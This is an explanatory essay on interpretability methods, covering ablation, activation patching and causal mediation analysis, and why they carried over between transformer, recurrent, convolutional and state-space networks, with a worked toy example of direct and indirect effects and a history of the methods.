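# Why causal intervention methods moved between neural network architectures: causal theory or access to activations

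## What has to be explained, and what are the two explanations?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The last layer's numbers are the output, for instance a probability for every word that might come next. A network has a very large number of weights that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes between input and output, and they change with every input. A component is any part of the network whose output a researcher can read or replace, from a single neuron (one number in a layer) to a whole layer.

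A network's architecture is its design: which computations it contains and how they connect, but not the weights it learns in training. Convolutional networks, developed mainly for images, apply the same small filter at every place in a picture, so each activation depends on a local patch of the layer below. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a running memory that each new item updates. Transformers, which date from 2017 and underlie most current language models, process all the positions in a text together and use attention heads to move information between them. State-space models such as Mamba return to a recurrent state, with rules for keeping or discarding information that depend on the current input, and have no attention heads. Transformers and Mamba both have a residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output, so information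 can bypass any layer.

### Three ways of interfering with a network

A researcher who wants to know what a component does can interfere with it and watch the output. The simplest way is ablation, which replaces the component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, an average, or a value from another input. If the network then does worse at a task, the component was contributing to it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this with the study of brain lesions, where neuroscientists infer a region's function from what a patient can no longer do.

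Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run of the network with the same component's activation on a different input. (It is also called "interchange intervention" or "causal tracing".) Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) give an example in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. A language model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", and the researcher stores all the activations from this clean run. In a second, corrupted run, Pelé replaces Jordan in the prompt and the model's answer changes to "soccer". In a third run, the model gets the Pelé prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored value from the Jordan run and lets the rest of the computation proceed normally. If "basketball" becomes more probable, that activation carried information about Jordan that the model uses to produce its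 answer. Repeating this for every layer and word position maps where that information affects the answer.

The other recurring task is indirect object identification, which means naming the person who receives something. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time. By swapping in activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. They explain the mechanism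 by describing what those heads do, so their explanation is hard to apply to a network without attention heads.

Causal mediation analysis came to neural networks from statistics, where it separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In the standard example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable through which part of the drug's effect passes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 percent and "she" about 22.4 percent. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures became 31.5 and 2.4 percent. To measure how much of this shift passes through one neuron, they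 kept the word "nurse" and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". Activation patching uses the same overwriting step, and mediation analysis adds a statistical definition of the result.

All three differ from methods that only read activations. The most common of these is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from the activations at one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond was using it.

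### What happened, and two ways to account for it

These methods have been used on several architectures. Before Vig and colleagues turned to transformers, researchers were already switching neurons on and off in image generators and editing the hidden states of recurrent language models. Since then, others have patched state-space models and, more recently, models that control robots. Some of the apparent spread is mostly a change in the kind of input. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports patching in networks that count objects in pictures, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports it in a network that classifies sounds, but these networks are all transformers, so the architecture hardly changed. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in their broad survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that most current techniques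 were developed in transformer language models, and they leave open which of them depend on that design. Still, ablation and patching are portable, meaning that they work on architectures for which nobody designed them, and it is reasonable to ask why.

The practical explanation is access: the methods need only the ability to read and overwrite activations. A network is a computer program, and its owner can stop it at any step, copy an array of numbers, change it and continue. The instruction that overwrites the array is much the same whether the numbers came from an attention head or a convolutional filter. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the naming task in a state-space model using a software library with named "hook points", where the user can intercept a value. General tools of this kind now exist, such as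 pyvene, which Stanford HAI lists as a single framework for interventions on neural models. Access also avoids the main obstacle that causal inference faces in medicine. A doctor cannot observe how the same patient would have fared on a different drug, but Vig and colleagues could run the same sentence through the same model under any intervention they chose.

According to the causal-theory explanation, the methods moved because the causal question they answer makes sense for any system whose parts can be manipulated. This explanation draws on interventionism, the view that X causes Y if some suitable manipulation of X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the wider family of theories, which treat causes as handles for manipulating effects. Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher James Woodward, define direct causes more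 strictly. Their definition applies regardless of what the system is made of, and requires that some possible intervention on X change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the system stays fixed.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, build a formal theory on a similar basis. They define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that determines its value from the values of the others. A neural network of any design fits this definition if its activations are treated as variables. Weather patterns and human brains can fit it too, and researchers have studied both, as well as networks, using causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, apply the same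 idea to interpretability research as a whole. In their account, the graph of a network's computations is already a causal graph, and every component in it is a possible mediator.

This second explanation contains two claims, one historical and one logical. The historical claim is that researchers carried the methods to new architectures because they had the theory and saw from it that the methods would apply. The logical claim is that the methods work on any architecture because the question they are used to answer doesn't depend on the architecture, whatever the people using them had read. The logical claim could hold even if the historical one fails, just as the law of the lever was true of people's levers long before anyone wrote it down. The historical claim could also hold if the logical one fails, since a theory can inspire a practice that it doesn't justify. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso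 write that their ablations take inspiration from causal inference, which is some evidence for the historical claim and almost none for the logical one.

### Procedure, interpretation and finding

"The method moved" can mean three things. A procedure carries over when a researcher can follow the same steps on the new network and get a number. An interpretation carries over when that number supports the same kind of conclusion as before. A finding carries over when the new network works the way the old one did.

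The interpretation can fail even when the procedure runs without errors. Many recent language models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each activation to a few small sub-networks from a larger pool. Barez and colleagues point out that patching one such layer may change which sub-networks later routers select, so the researcher cannot easily separate the patched information's effect on the output from the effect of the rerouting. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe more general limits in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If replacing an activation changes how often the model refuses, the experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect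 will persist on new kinds of prompt.

Findings are even more fragile and can fail to carry over between closely related architectures. *Convergence Without Understanding (2026)* compares language models that have ordinary attention with models that have grouped-query attention, a design that uses less memory because several heads share some of their inputs. The most influential single head had a flip rate of 43 to 63 percent in the ordinary models, but only 20 percent in the grouped-query models. The same causal analysis ran on both designs, but a conclusion about the importance of individual heads in one would have been misleading about the other.

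Occasionally researchers transfer a finding to another model without repeating the search that produced it. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took a direction in activation space that governs refusal in one model and used a fitted map to translate it into another, across 110 pairs of models. Transferring a finding this way is different from running activation patching on a new architecture, so evidence about one should not count as evidence about the other.

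The access explanation is basically about procedures, while the logical claim is mostly about interpretations. Neither implies anything about findings. A good deal of confusion comes from automatically counting a study that reports similar results in two architectures as a success for causal theory.

### Why the evidence rarely decides between them

Every intervention inside a network requires access to its activations and is also a manipulation of the kind interventionism describes. A successful move to a new architecture therefore fits both explanations equally well. Geiger and colleagues, who make the fullest case for the theory, point out that researchers can measure and manipulate the smallest variables in a network with perfect precision, which they can't do in a brain or an economy. Neural network research is the one field where the theory has spread so quickly, and access there is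 complete, so the two proposed causes are almost perfectly correlated.

Both sides accept that access to activations is necessary, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Making progress requires looking at the four kinds of cases where the two explanations lead to different expectations.

| Kind of case | Expected if access is enough | Expected if causal theory does the work |
|---|---|---|
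| Methods that only read activations | They move at least as easily as patching, because they need less | They have no special reason to move, and causal methods should do better |
| Causal methods that need more than activations | They lag behind patching, and more so the more they need | They move about as well as patching, because their question is equally well defined |
| Methods that depend on one type of component | They stop where the component is missing, until someone finds another place to intervene | They stop too, but the causal question remains and guides the choice of a substitute |
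| Failures after a move | They come from values that researchers cannot read or overwrite | They come from interventions that violate a causal assumption, even with full access |

The comparison between reading methods and demanding causal methods is mainly evidence about the historical claim. One reading method is the tuned lens, which turns the activations of a middle layer into a guess at the next word. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) extended it from transformers to two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. If methods like this one spread as readily as patching did, causal theory was not necessary for the spread. However, Paulo and colleagues note that the tuned lens depends conceptually on a particular kind of residual block, which transformers and modern recurrent networks share. Some methods may have moved simply because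 the new architectures resembled the old ones, which would support neither explanation.

Full tests of causal abstraction are among the most demanding methods, because the researcher must first propose a high-level causal model of the task. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) observes that activation patching involves a closely related operation but does not necessarily assume such a model. If activation patching has spread much further between architectures, then a method's requirements affect its spread more than theory does. This would not refute the logical claim, since a method can be valid for every architecture and still be too laborious for most people to use.

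Methods that depend on one component give weaker evidence for choosing between the explanations, because both predict that such methods will be hard to transfer. Mueller and colleagues judge that many types of mediator generalise across architectures, with attention heads as the main exception. Sharma and colleagues found that techniques for patching attention paths did not carry over to Mamba as easily as ordinary patching. The more useful evidence is how researchers repaired such methods, and whether they used causal reasoning to decide what would count as an equivalent experiment.

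When a method fails after a move, the reason for the failure is probably the most informative evidence. *Does Explainability Transfer? (2026)* tested methods that highlight the parts of an image responsible for a classification. One of them, Grad-CAM, located objects well in convolutional networks and in several kinds of vision transformer, with scores of up to 1.00. On two transformers with a form of attention that takes less compute, its scores fell to 0.70 and 0.55. The researchers had all the access the method requires, so access does not guarantee a useful answer. But Grad-CAM does not intervene on components, and its decline is not evidence that causal theory would have prevented the problem. The mixture-of-experts case is closer to the kind of evidence that would support the causal-theory explanation, because researchers had full access and the procedure ran, but the difficulty can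 be stated precisely only by asking which path the effect took.

Nobody appears to have tested the two explanations against each other. The studies of Mamba come closest, but they focused on whether particular methods would work there rather than why. A direct test would compare pairs of methods that need the same access to activations, one with a causal justification and one without, and record how well each worked on the same series of new architectures. Without such a test, the case for either explanation rests on evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes, much of it with methods they chose because they expected them to work.

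## What do the methods compute, and where does causal theory enter?

Activation patching takes three runs of a network and a subtraction. A network small enough to work by hand shows every step. It has one input, x, two components, m and b, that each copy the input, and an output, y, that counts m twice:

m = x
b = x
y = 2m + b

Let x = 1 be the clean input and x = 0 the corrupted one. In the clean run, m and b are both 1, so y is 3, and the researcher stores the value of m. In the corrupted run, m, b and y are all 0. For the patched run, the researcher feeds in x = 0 again, overwrites m with its stored value of 1, and lets the last line run as usual. Component b is still 0, so y is 2.

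A real model's output is a long list of probabilities, and the researcher has to reduce it to one number, the metric. Millière and Buckner mention two choices for a language model: the probability of the correct word, and the difference between the logits of the correct and the wrong word. (Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities in its last step.) To compare results across prompts, researchers often divide the change by the gap between the two ordinary runs:

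normalised indirect effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For m this is (2 − 0) / (3 − 0), or about 0.67, and the same procedure gives b about 0.33. A score of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean output completely. Scores can fall outside that range, because a patch can push the output past its clean value or in the wrong direction. If the clean and corrupted outputs are close, the denominator is small and the score becomes unstable.

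The researcher can also run the experiment in reverse, feeding in x = 1 and overwriting m with 0, its value from the corrupted run. This lowers y from 3 to 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this direction noising and the first one denoising. Here m's measured effect is 2 of the 3 units in both directions.

Ablation also overwrites an activation, but with a value that doesn't require a second prompt. Setting m to zero in the clean run also lowers y by 2, but only because zero is m's corrupted value. If m stored x + 5 instead and the last line compensated, so that y = 2m + b − 10, the network would give the same output for every input, and patching m would still change y by 2 in both directions. But zeroing m would now take y from 3 to −9, a drop of 12. Replacing m with its average over the two inputs would lower y by 1. Heimersheim and Nanda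 consider averages slightly more principled than zeros, since an activation of zero has no special meaning.

None of this requires the word "cause". The researcher needs causal theory to explain what the 2 measures and why the 12 is a worse answer to the same question.

### The overwrite as an intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a causal system as a structural causal model, a list of equations with one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and an error term that covers whatever the model leaves out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each equation stands for a separate mechanism, which someone could disrupt without disturbing the rest. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant. Pearl writes this with the do-operator, so do(m = 1) means that m is set to 1 from outside rather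 than observed to be 1.

The difference matters whenever two variables share a cause. Low air pressure pushes a barometer's needle down and brings storms. A low reading is therefore evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand does not make a storm more likely.

The three lines of the toy network are a structural causal model with no error terms. The patched run is do(m = 1), which replaces m = x with m = 1 and keeps the other two lines. A trained network has the same form but far more lines. Because its weights are fixed, the researcher knows every equation exactly, and Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory for this reason.

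An economist, by contrast, has to estimate the equations from data, and different equations can fit the same data. In every ordinary run of the toy network, m and b are equal, so y = 2m + b, y = 3m and y = 3b all fit every observation. Overwriting b once is enough to show which equation is correct.

Geiger and colleagues accept that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, in the form of its weights and functions, but nobody can understand the network from them. Researchers therefore intervene on a network to summarise a fully known mechanism in a form people can understand, whereas they run clinical trials to look for a mechanism that is hidden.

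Some ways of changing a variable are poor tests of what it causes. For example, patients who are given a useless drug may improve because of the placebo effect, in which the act of giving the drug affects the outcome independently of the drug itself. The philosopher James Woodward rules out such cases with four conditions that an intervention on X must meet to test whether X causes Y. Overwriting an activation meets all four conditions.

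| Woodward's condition | In a patched run |
|---|---|
| The intervention alone determines X | The stored value replaces whatever the earlier layers computed |
| The intervention affects Y only through X | The program changes one array and nothing else |
| No cause of the intervention affects Y by a route that avoids X | The stored value comes from a separate run, and the input of that run is absent from this one |
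| Y's other causes keep their values, unless they lie between X and Y | Components that do not depend on X keep the values they had |

Clinical researchers use randomisation and blinding to approximate these conditions. Someone with access to activations meets them by construction, even without having heard of Woodward, which supports the access explanation. But the conditions do not require the inserted value to be one the network would ever produce. Zeroing m in the shifted network met all four conditions and still gave the misleading loss of 12.

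### From seeing to imagining

Pearl and Dana Mackenzie arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) labels seeing, doing and imagining. The first rung covers associations, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. The second covers interventions, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. The third covers counterfactuals about a case that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Data from a lower rung generally cannot settle a question on a higher one. Probes belong on the first rung and ablation on the second.

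Counterfactuals are difficult because they concern one individual under two conditions, with everything else about that individual unchanged. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) says that reasoning about them requires a structural causal model, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) adds that the model must be fully specified, including its mechanisms. Nobody has such a model for a headache. A neural network is itself such a model, and running the same prompt again reproduces every activation, so the researcher can answer "what would the output have been if m had been 1?" by rerunning the network with m set to 1. This nearly closes the gap between the second and third rungs, which takes up much of the literature on causal inference.

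### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis addresses a third-rung question. In the drug and aspirin example, the question is how much of the drug's effect on a patient came through the aspirin. The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland gave this question a counterfactual form in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), and Pearl connected it to causal graphs in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001).

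Pearl distinguishes two ways of holding the mediator fixed. For a controlled direct effect, the researcher sets every patient's aspirin to the same chosen dose and compares treated with untreated patients. For a natural direct effect, the researcher instead sets each patient's aspirin to the dose that patient would have taken without the drug. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because the direct route contains no variable to hold fixed. The only way to define an indirect effect is to leave the treatment alone and change the mediator to the value it would have had under the other treatment, which is what activation patching does to a component.

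Y(clean) is the output of the clean run, and Y(clean, m corrupted) is the output when the input is clean but m has its corrupted value. The effects are as follows.

| Effect | Formula | In the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(clean) − Y(corrupted) | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Pure indirect effect (denoising) | Y(corrupted, m clean) − Y(corrupted) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Natural indirect effect (noising) | Y(clean) − Y(clean, m corrupted) | 3 − 1 = 2 |
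| Pure direct effect | Y(clean, m corrupted) − Y(corrupted) | 1 − 0 = 1 |

These names follow *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), but other authors use them differently. Pearl (2001) used "natural indirect effect" for the denoising quantity, and Robins and Greenland called the noising quantity the "total indirect effect". *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that Pearl also took over Robins and Greenland's pure direct effect and renamed it "natural". Geiger and colleagues define a single "indirect effect", which is the noising quantity. A reader who matches effects by name across two patching studies can easily compare different quantities.

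By their formulas, the natural indirect effect and the pure direct effect always add up to the total effect. The two indirect effects are equal here because the last line of the toy network is a weighted sum, so changing b does not alter how much a change in m affects the output. When later computation combines m and b nonlinearly, the two indirect effects can differ, and the difference is the interaction effect.

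Medical researchers usually cannot measure these quantities. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising only the treatment does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each person receives both the treatment and the control at different times. Such a trial is like having the clean and corrupted runs but not the patched run, which combines one input with the mediator value from another and does not occur unless someone creates it.

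The explanations from causal theory and from access to activations depend on each other most closely here. Statisticians had defined indirect effects decades before anyone patched a transformer, but they could seldom compute one without assumptions they could not check. Access to activations made the computation trivial, but access alone does not show that these particular differences are the ones worth computing.

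Pearl's paper also defines the effect that travels along any chosen set of routes through a graph. Computing it means giving each equation the clean values of its inputs on a chosen route and the corrupted values of all its other inputs. Pearl noted that some of these path-specific effects cannot be recovered from data, even in simple models with no hidden common causes. Researchers who study neural networks compute them directly and call this path patching. A path patch changes what one chosen receiver gets from a component, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream of that component.

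Path patching distinguishes between two cases in which ordinary patching gives the same result. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, component A might influence the output only through B, or it might influence the output directly while B reads A and boosts the signal.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda interpret denoising as a test of whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether that activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The distinction is visible in logic gates but not in the additive network, where denoising m restores two thirds of the output and noising it removes two thirds.

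Suppose the last line made y equal to 1 only when m and b are both 1, an AND gate. Denoising m alone leaves y at 0 because b is still 0, so m's score is 0. Noising m changes y to 0, so its score is 1. With an OR gate, where either input is enough to make y equal to 1, the scores reverse. Denoising m restores y to 1, and noising m leaves y at 1 because b is still 1. A researcher who used only denoising would miss both inputs to the AND gate, and one who used only noising would miss both inputs to the OR gate.

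Pearl describes a patient who behaves like an AND gate. The patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. Neither the treatment nor the aspirin does anything alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

Networks also contain OR gates. In GPT-2 small's circuit for naming the indirect object, some heads take over when a researcher ablates the heads that normally supply the name. Noising the main heads therefore makes them look less important than they are.

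A component that is sufficient in this sense may not perform the whole computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompts are random words, denoising that neuron alone restores "Prize", because its stored activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the representations of both words.

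Both terms also depend on the pair of prompts. A component is "necessary" while the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt, and "sufficient" given everything the two prompts have in common. A noising study of one architecture and a denoising study of another can therefore give different results about which components matter, even if the two networks work in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda present this as advice from experience and argue from logic gates, without the mediation formulas, but their distinction closely follows the one between natural and pure indirect effects.

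### Ablation, mediation and patching as one kind of test

Mediation analysis assigns a number to a component but does not show what the component computes. Geiger and colleagues want to test claims about what a component computes, and they argue that ablation, mediation and patching are all special cases of their test.

Their worked example uses two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. The researcher proposes that a network follows this algorithm, and aligns each intermediate result with a group of neurons. Four neurons in the first hidden layer stand for "the first pair matches" and the other four for "the second pair matches".

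The test performs an interchange intervention on both the algorithm and the network. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. The intervention replaces the result for the first pair with the result from a second input, whose first pair is a square and a triangle. The algorithm then has two pairs that don't match, so its answer becomes True. If the alignment is right, copying the activations of the four corresponding neurons from the second input into the network's run on the first should also change the network's answer to True.

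With three shapes and four places there are 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 ways to pair an original input with a source for one of the groups. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on every permitted intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues built this network by hand to meet that standard. Trained networks usually meet it only in part, and the theory has a graded version for them.

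The older methods correspond to very small algorithms. For mediation, the high-level model is a chain in which the input affects a mediator and the mediator affects the output. If the network fits this chain, with no direct arrow from input to output, the component matched to the mediator carries the entire effect. For ablation, the output depends on the input and on a switch that indicates whether the researcher has removed the component. Geiger and colleagues conclude that, because the switch has only two positions, an ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. Patching is the same operation as an interchange intervention.

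The framework makes the three methods clearer by ordering them by how much each assumes and how much each can establish, and nothing in its definitions refers to a transformer. But it covers so much that it is weaker evidence for the causal-theory explanation than it seems. Geiger and colleagues also fit LIME into it, a method that explains a single prediction by training a simple model to imitate the network's outputs on similar inputs. LIME doesn't use activations, and by their own account its inventors did not conceive it as a causal method. Since a method that arose without causal theory can later be redescribed in its terms, redescribing patching the same way does not show that patching depended on the theory. It supports the logical claim that the question makes sense for any network, but is not evidence for or against the historical claim.

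### What the theory supplies

First, the theory gives researchers a defined quantity. The question "How important is this component?" has no single answer, but the pure indirect effect of m on y has exactly one value for a given pair of inputs, whether m is a filter in a convolutional network or part of the state of a recurrent one.

In the version of interventionism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for deterministic systems, a causal effect is the difference between Y's values under two settings of X, in stated background circumstances. So readers can interpret a patched output of 2 only if the researcher also reports the corrupted output of 0. The background matters because, in a nonlinear system, the effect of the same change in X can depend on the values of Y's other causes.

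Finally, the theory justifies interpreting the result as how much changing this activation shifts the answer on these prompts. As in the refusal example, this interpretation is limited to the tested conditions.

### What it leaves blank

In the general formula that Mueller and colleagues give, an indirect effect is a metric measured with the mediator at its ordinary value minus the same metric measured with the mediator at an alternative value. The researcher has to choose the metric, the mediator and the alternative value, and the formula is equally valid for good and bad choices.

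Mueller and colleagues list three common sources for the alternative value: another input with a different answer, an average over many inputs, and zero. A researcher who uses another input must still choose which one. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the results depend on that choice with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates those that register the language. A contrast between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates those that determine which fact the model retrieves. All of these experiments measure genuine indirect effects in the same network, but a component that scores highly in one may score zero in another. The theory also does not determine which input to call clean. In the comparison of "nurse" with "man", neither sentence is the correct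 one, and swapping the labels turns a denoising experiment into a noising one.

The choice of metric can also change the answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer's logits are a sum of contributions from its components, while its probabilities come from passing the logits through a nonlinear function. Suppose the toy network similarly converted y into a probability with the standard logistic curve. Outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would become probabilities of about 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Component m accounts for 67 percent of the total effect on y in both directions, but for 84 percent of the total effect on the probability by denoising and 49 percent by noising. The network and the intervention are the same under both metrics, and causal theory does not favour either one.

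The choice of component has the most to do with architecture. Mueller and colleagues point out that a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible subsets, and that the meaningful component may not be any of them, because networks often represent a concept as a direction across many neurons. Very large components are easy to patch, but the researcher learns little from doing so. Patching m and b together in the toy network restores all 3 units, just as patching a complete layer restores the full effect in any network where nothing bypasses that layer.

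Mueller and colleagues remark in a diagram caption that many kinds of mediator carry over to other architectures, with attention heads the main exception. This is an observation about which parts other networks contain, not a test result. Convolutional networks and Mamba also have neurons, whole layers and directions, so experiments on these need no redesign. For an attention head, researchers need to find a substitute. The definition of an indirect effect does not narrow their choice, because it applies to every variable in the new network, including those that have nothing in common with an attention head.

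## Did the methods need causal theory in order to spread?

If researchers extended these methods to new kinds of systems because causal theory implied that the methods would apply, the theory must have come first. But for ablation, the oldest of the methods, most of the theory came later.

### From brains to networks

Ablation began as the surgical removal of brain tissue to find out what it does, a practice that *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) traces back more than two hundred years. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the word in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, published in 1975. He was discussing programs assembled from separate modules, each with its own kind of knowledge, not neural networks. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) recounts his argument that engineers who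 have built every part of a system may still not know how much each part contributes. They can find out by removing one part and measuring how well the rest performs. The method's one practical requirement was that the system keep working, if less well, with a part missing.

The philosopher David Lewis published a counterfactual theory of causation in 1973, before Newell gave the tutorial. But Robins and Greenland didn't define direct and indirect effects until 18 years after the tutorial, and Pearl published his definitions 27 years after it.

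By the late 1980s, researchers were also deleting parts of neural networks. Mueller and colleagues cite work from 1988 and 1990 that pruned networks until they were small enough for a person to interpret. Another pruning method from 1990 was called "optimal brain damage". These examples are limited as evidence of early ablation, because pruning removes whatever a network can spare, whereas ablation removes a component to find out what goes wrong without it. Mueller and colleagues add that many networks of the time were simple enough to understand directly, and that interest in intervention experiments had not yet developed.

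In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues took both their method, ablation, and their research question from neuroscience. They started with a small, fully connected network that classified handwritten digits with 94.6 percent accuracy. They removed the 20 neurons in its first hidden layer one at a time, by setting each neuron's incoming weights to zero. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, mostly because the network could no longer recognise 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another lowered it by 11.6 points, mainly on the digit 1, while removing any one of four others had little effect. Removing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

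Meyes and colleagues also removed neurons in pairs. Removing one pair made the network misread more than half of the 6s, although it still recognised those same images when they removed either neuron alone. They correctly interpreted this interaction effect as redundancy, without using the formulas of mediation analysis.

They then moved to VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They removed groups of similar filters, up to a quarter of a layer at a time, and found that the damage was much worse in two layers than in the others. When they retrained the damaged network, it recovered most of its accuracy after one pass through the training data, even with about 80 percent of the filters in one of those two layers removed.

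A year earlier, Lillian and colleagues had ablated a convolutional network that guided a robot moving a metal loop along a bent wire without letting the two touch. They divided the neurons of one layer into ten groups, removed one group at a time, and compared five separately trained copies of the network. Removing a group pushed the robot's movement in one direction regardless of the image, and each type of group they identified appeared in at least four of the five copies.

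Neither study cites any causal theory. In 2025 Hütten, Meisen and colleagues extended the method to three transformers that detect objects in images, and they still presented it as inspired by neuroscience. Zeroing half the weights in the encoder's attention layers lowered the oldest model's score by 39 percentage points on a measure of how accurately it located objects. The drop was about half as large in a successor that attends to fewer places in the image. Researchers in this line of work have therefore extended ablation from fully connected networks to convolutional networks, a robot controller and transformers, using an analogy with brains as their justification.

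### Switching units on and off

Two studies from November 2018 allow a rough comparison of work with and without causal theory. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional networks that generate pictures of scenes such as churches and kitchens. They first looked for units that were active wherever the picture contained a particular kind of object, such as a tree. A unit can be active where there are trees without producing them, so they then forced sets of units to zero or to a fixed high value and used a second network to measure how much of the picture was tree. They called the average difference in tree area between the two conditions the average causal effect, citing the statistician Paul Holland and Pearl.

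Turning off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms, but only shrank tables and chairs. Turning off 20 units that produced visual flaws improved a standard image quality score from 43.2 to 27.1, where lower is better. Turning off 20 random units did not change the score.

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues studied recurrent networks. They ranked 500 neurons by how closely each one matched neurons in separately trained models. Setting the top 50 to zero lowered an English–Spanish model's BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50.

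They could also steer the translations by changing neuron activations. Setting a neuron to a value computed from its average activations on past-tense and present-tense words changed verbs from past to present 67 percent of the time. Changing grammatical gender worked only 21 percent of the time. They cited no work on causal theory.

The two teams worked in much the same way, overwriting activations and checking that the units they had chosen mattered more than others. One team took the definition of its average from causal theory. Bau, Zhu and colleagues expected their method to work on other kinds of image generator, and Bau, Belinkov and colleagues expected theirs to work on transformers. Researchers evidently did not need causal theory to expect their methods to work elsewhere.

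### The explicit import in 2020

Belinkov also worked on the study by Vig and colleagues that brought mediation analysis into research on language models. They adopted it to learn more than probes could show, and because tests of a model's answers could not show which parts of the model produced those answers.

Vig et al. (2020) filled 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". For each prompt, they divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the pronoun that fits it. This ratio was 0.14 for the nurse prompt and rose to 13.1 when they replaced "nurse" with "man". They defined the total effect as the proportional increase in the ratio, which was about 93 for this prompt and averaged 112 for GPT-2 small. The average was only 0.12 in a copy of the model with random weights, so the bias came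 from training.

Patching 4 percent of the neurons from the "man" sentence into the "nurse" sentence was enough to match the effect of patching all of them. In a second experiment, on ambiguous pronouns, changing the attention patterns in ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing them in every head.

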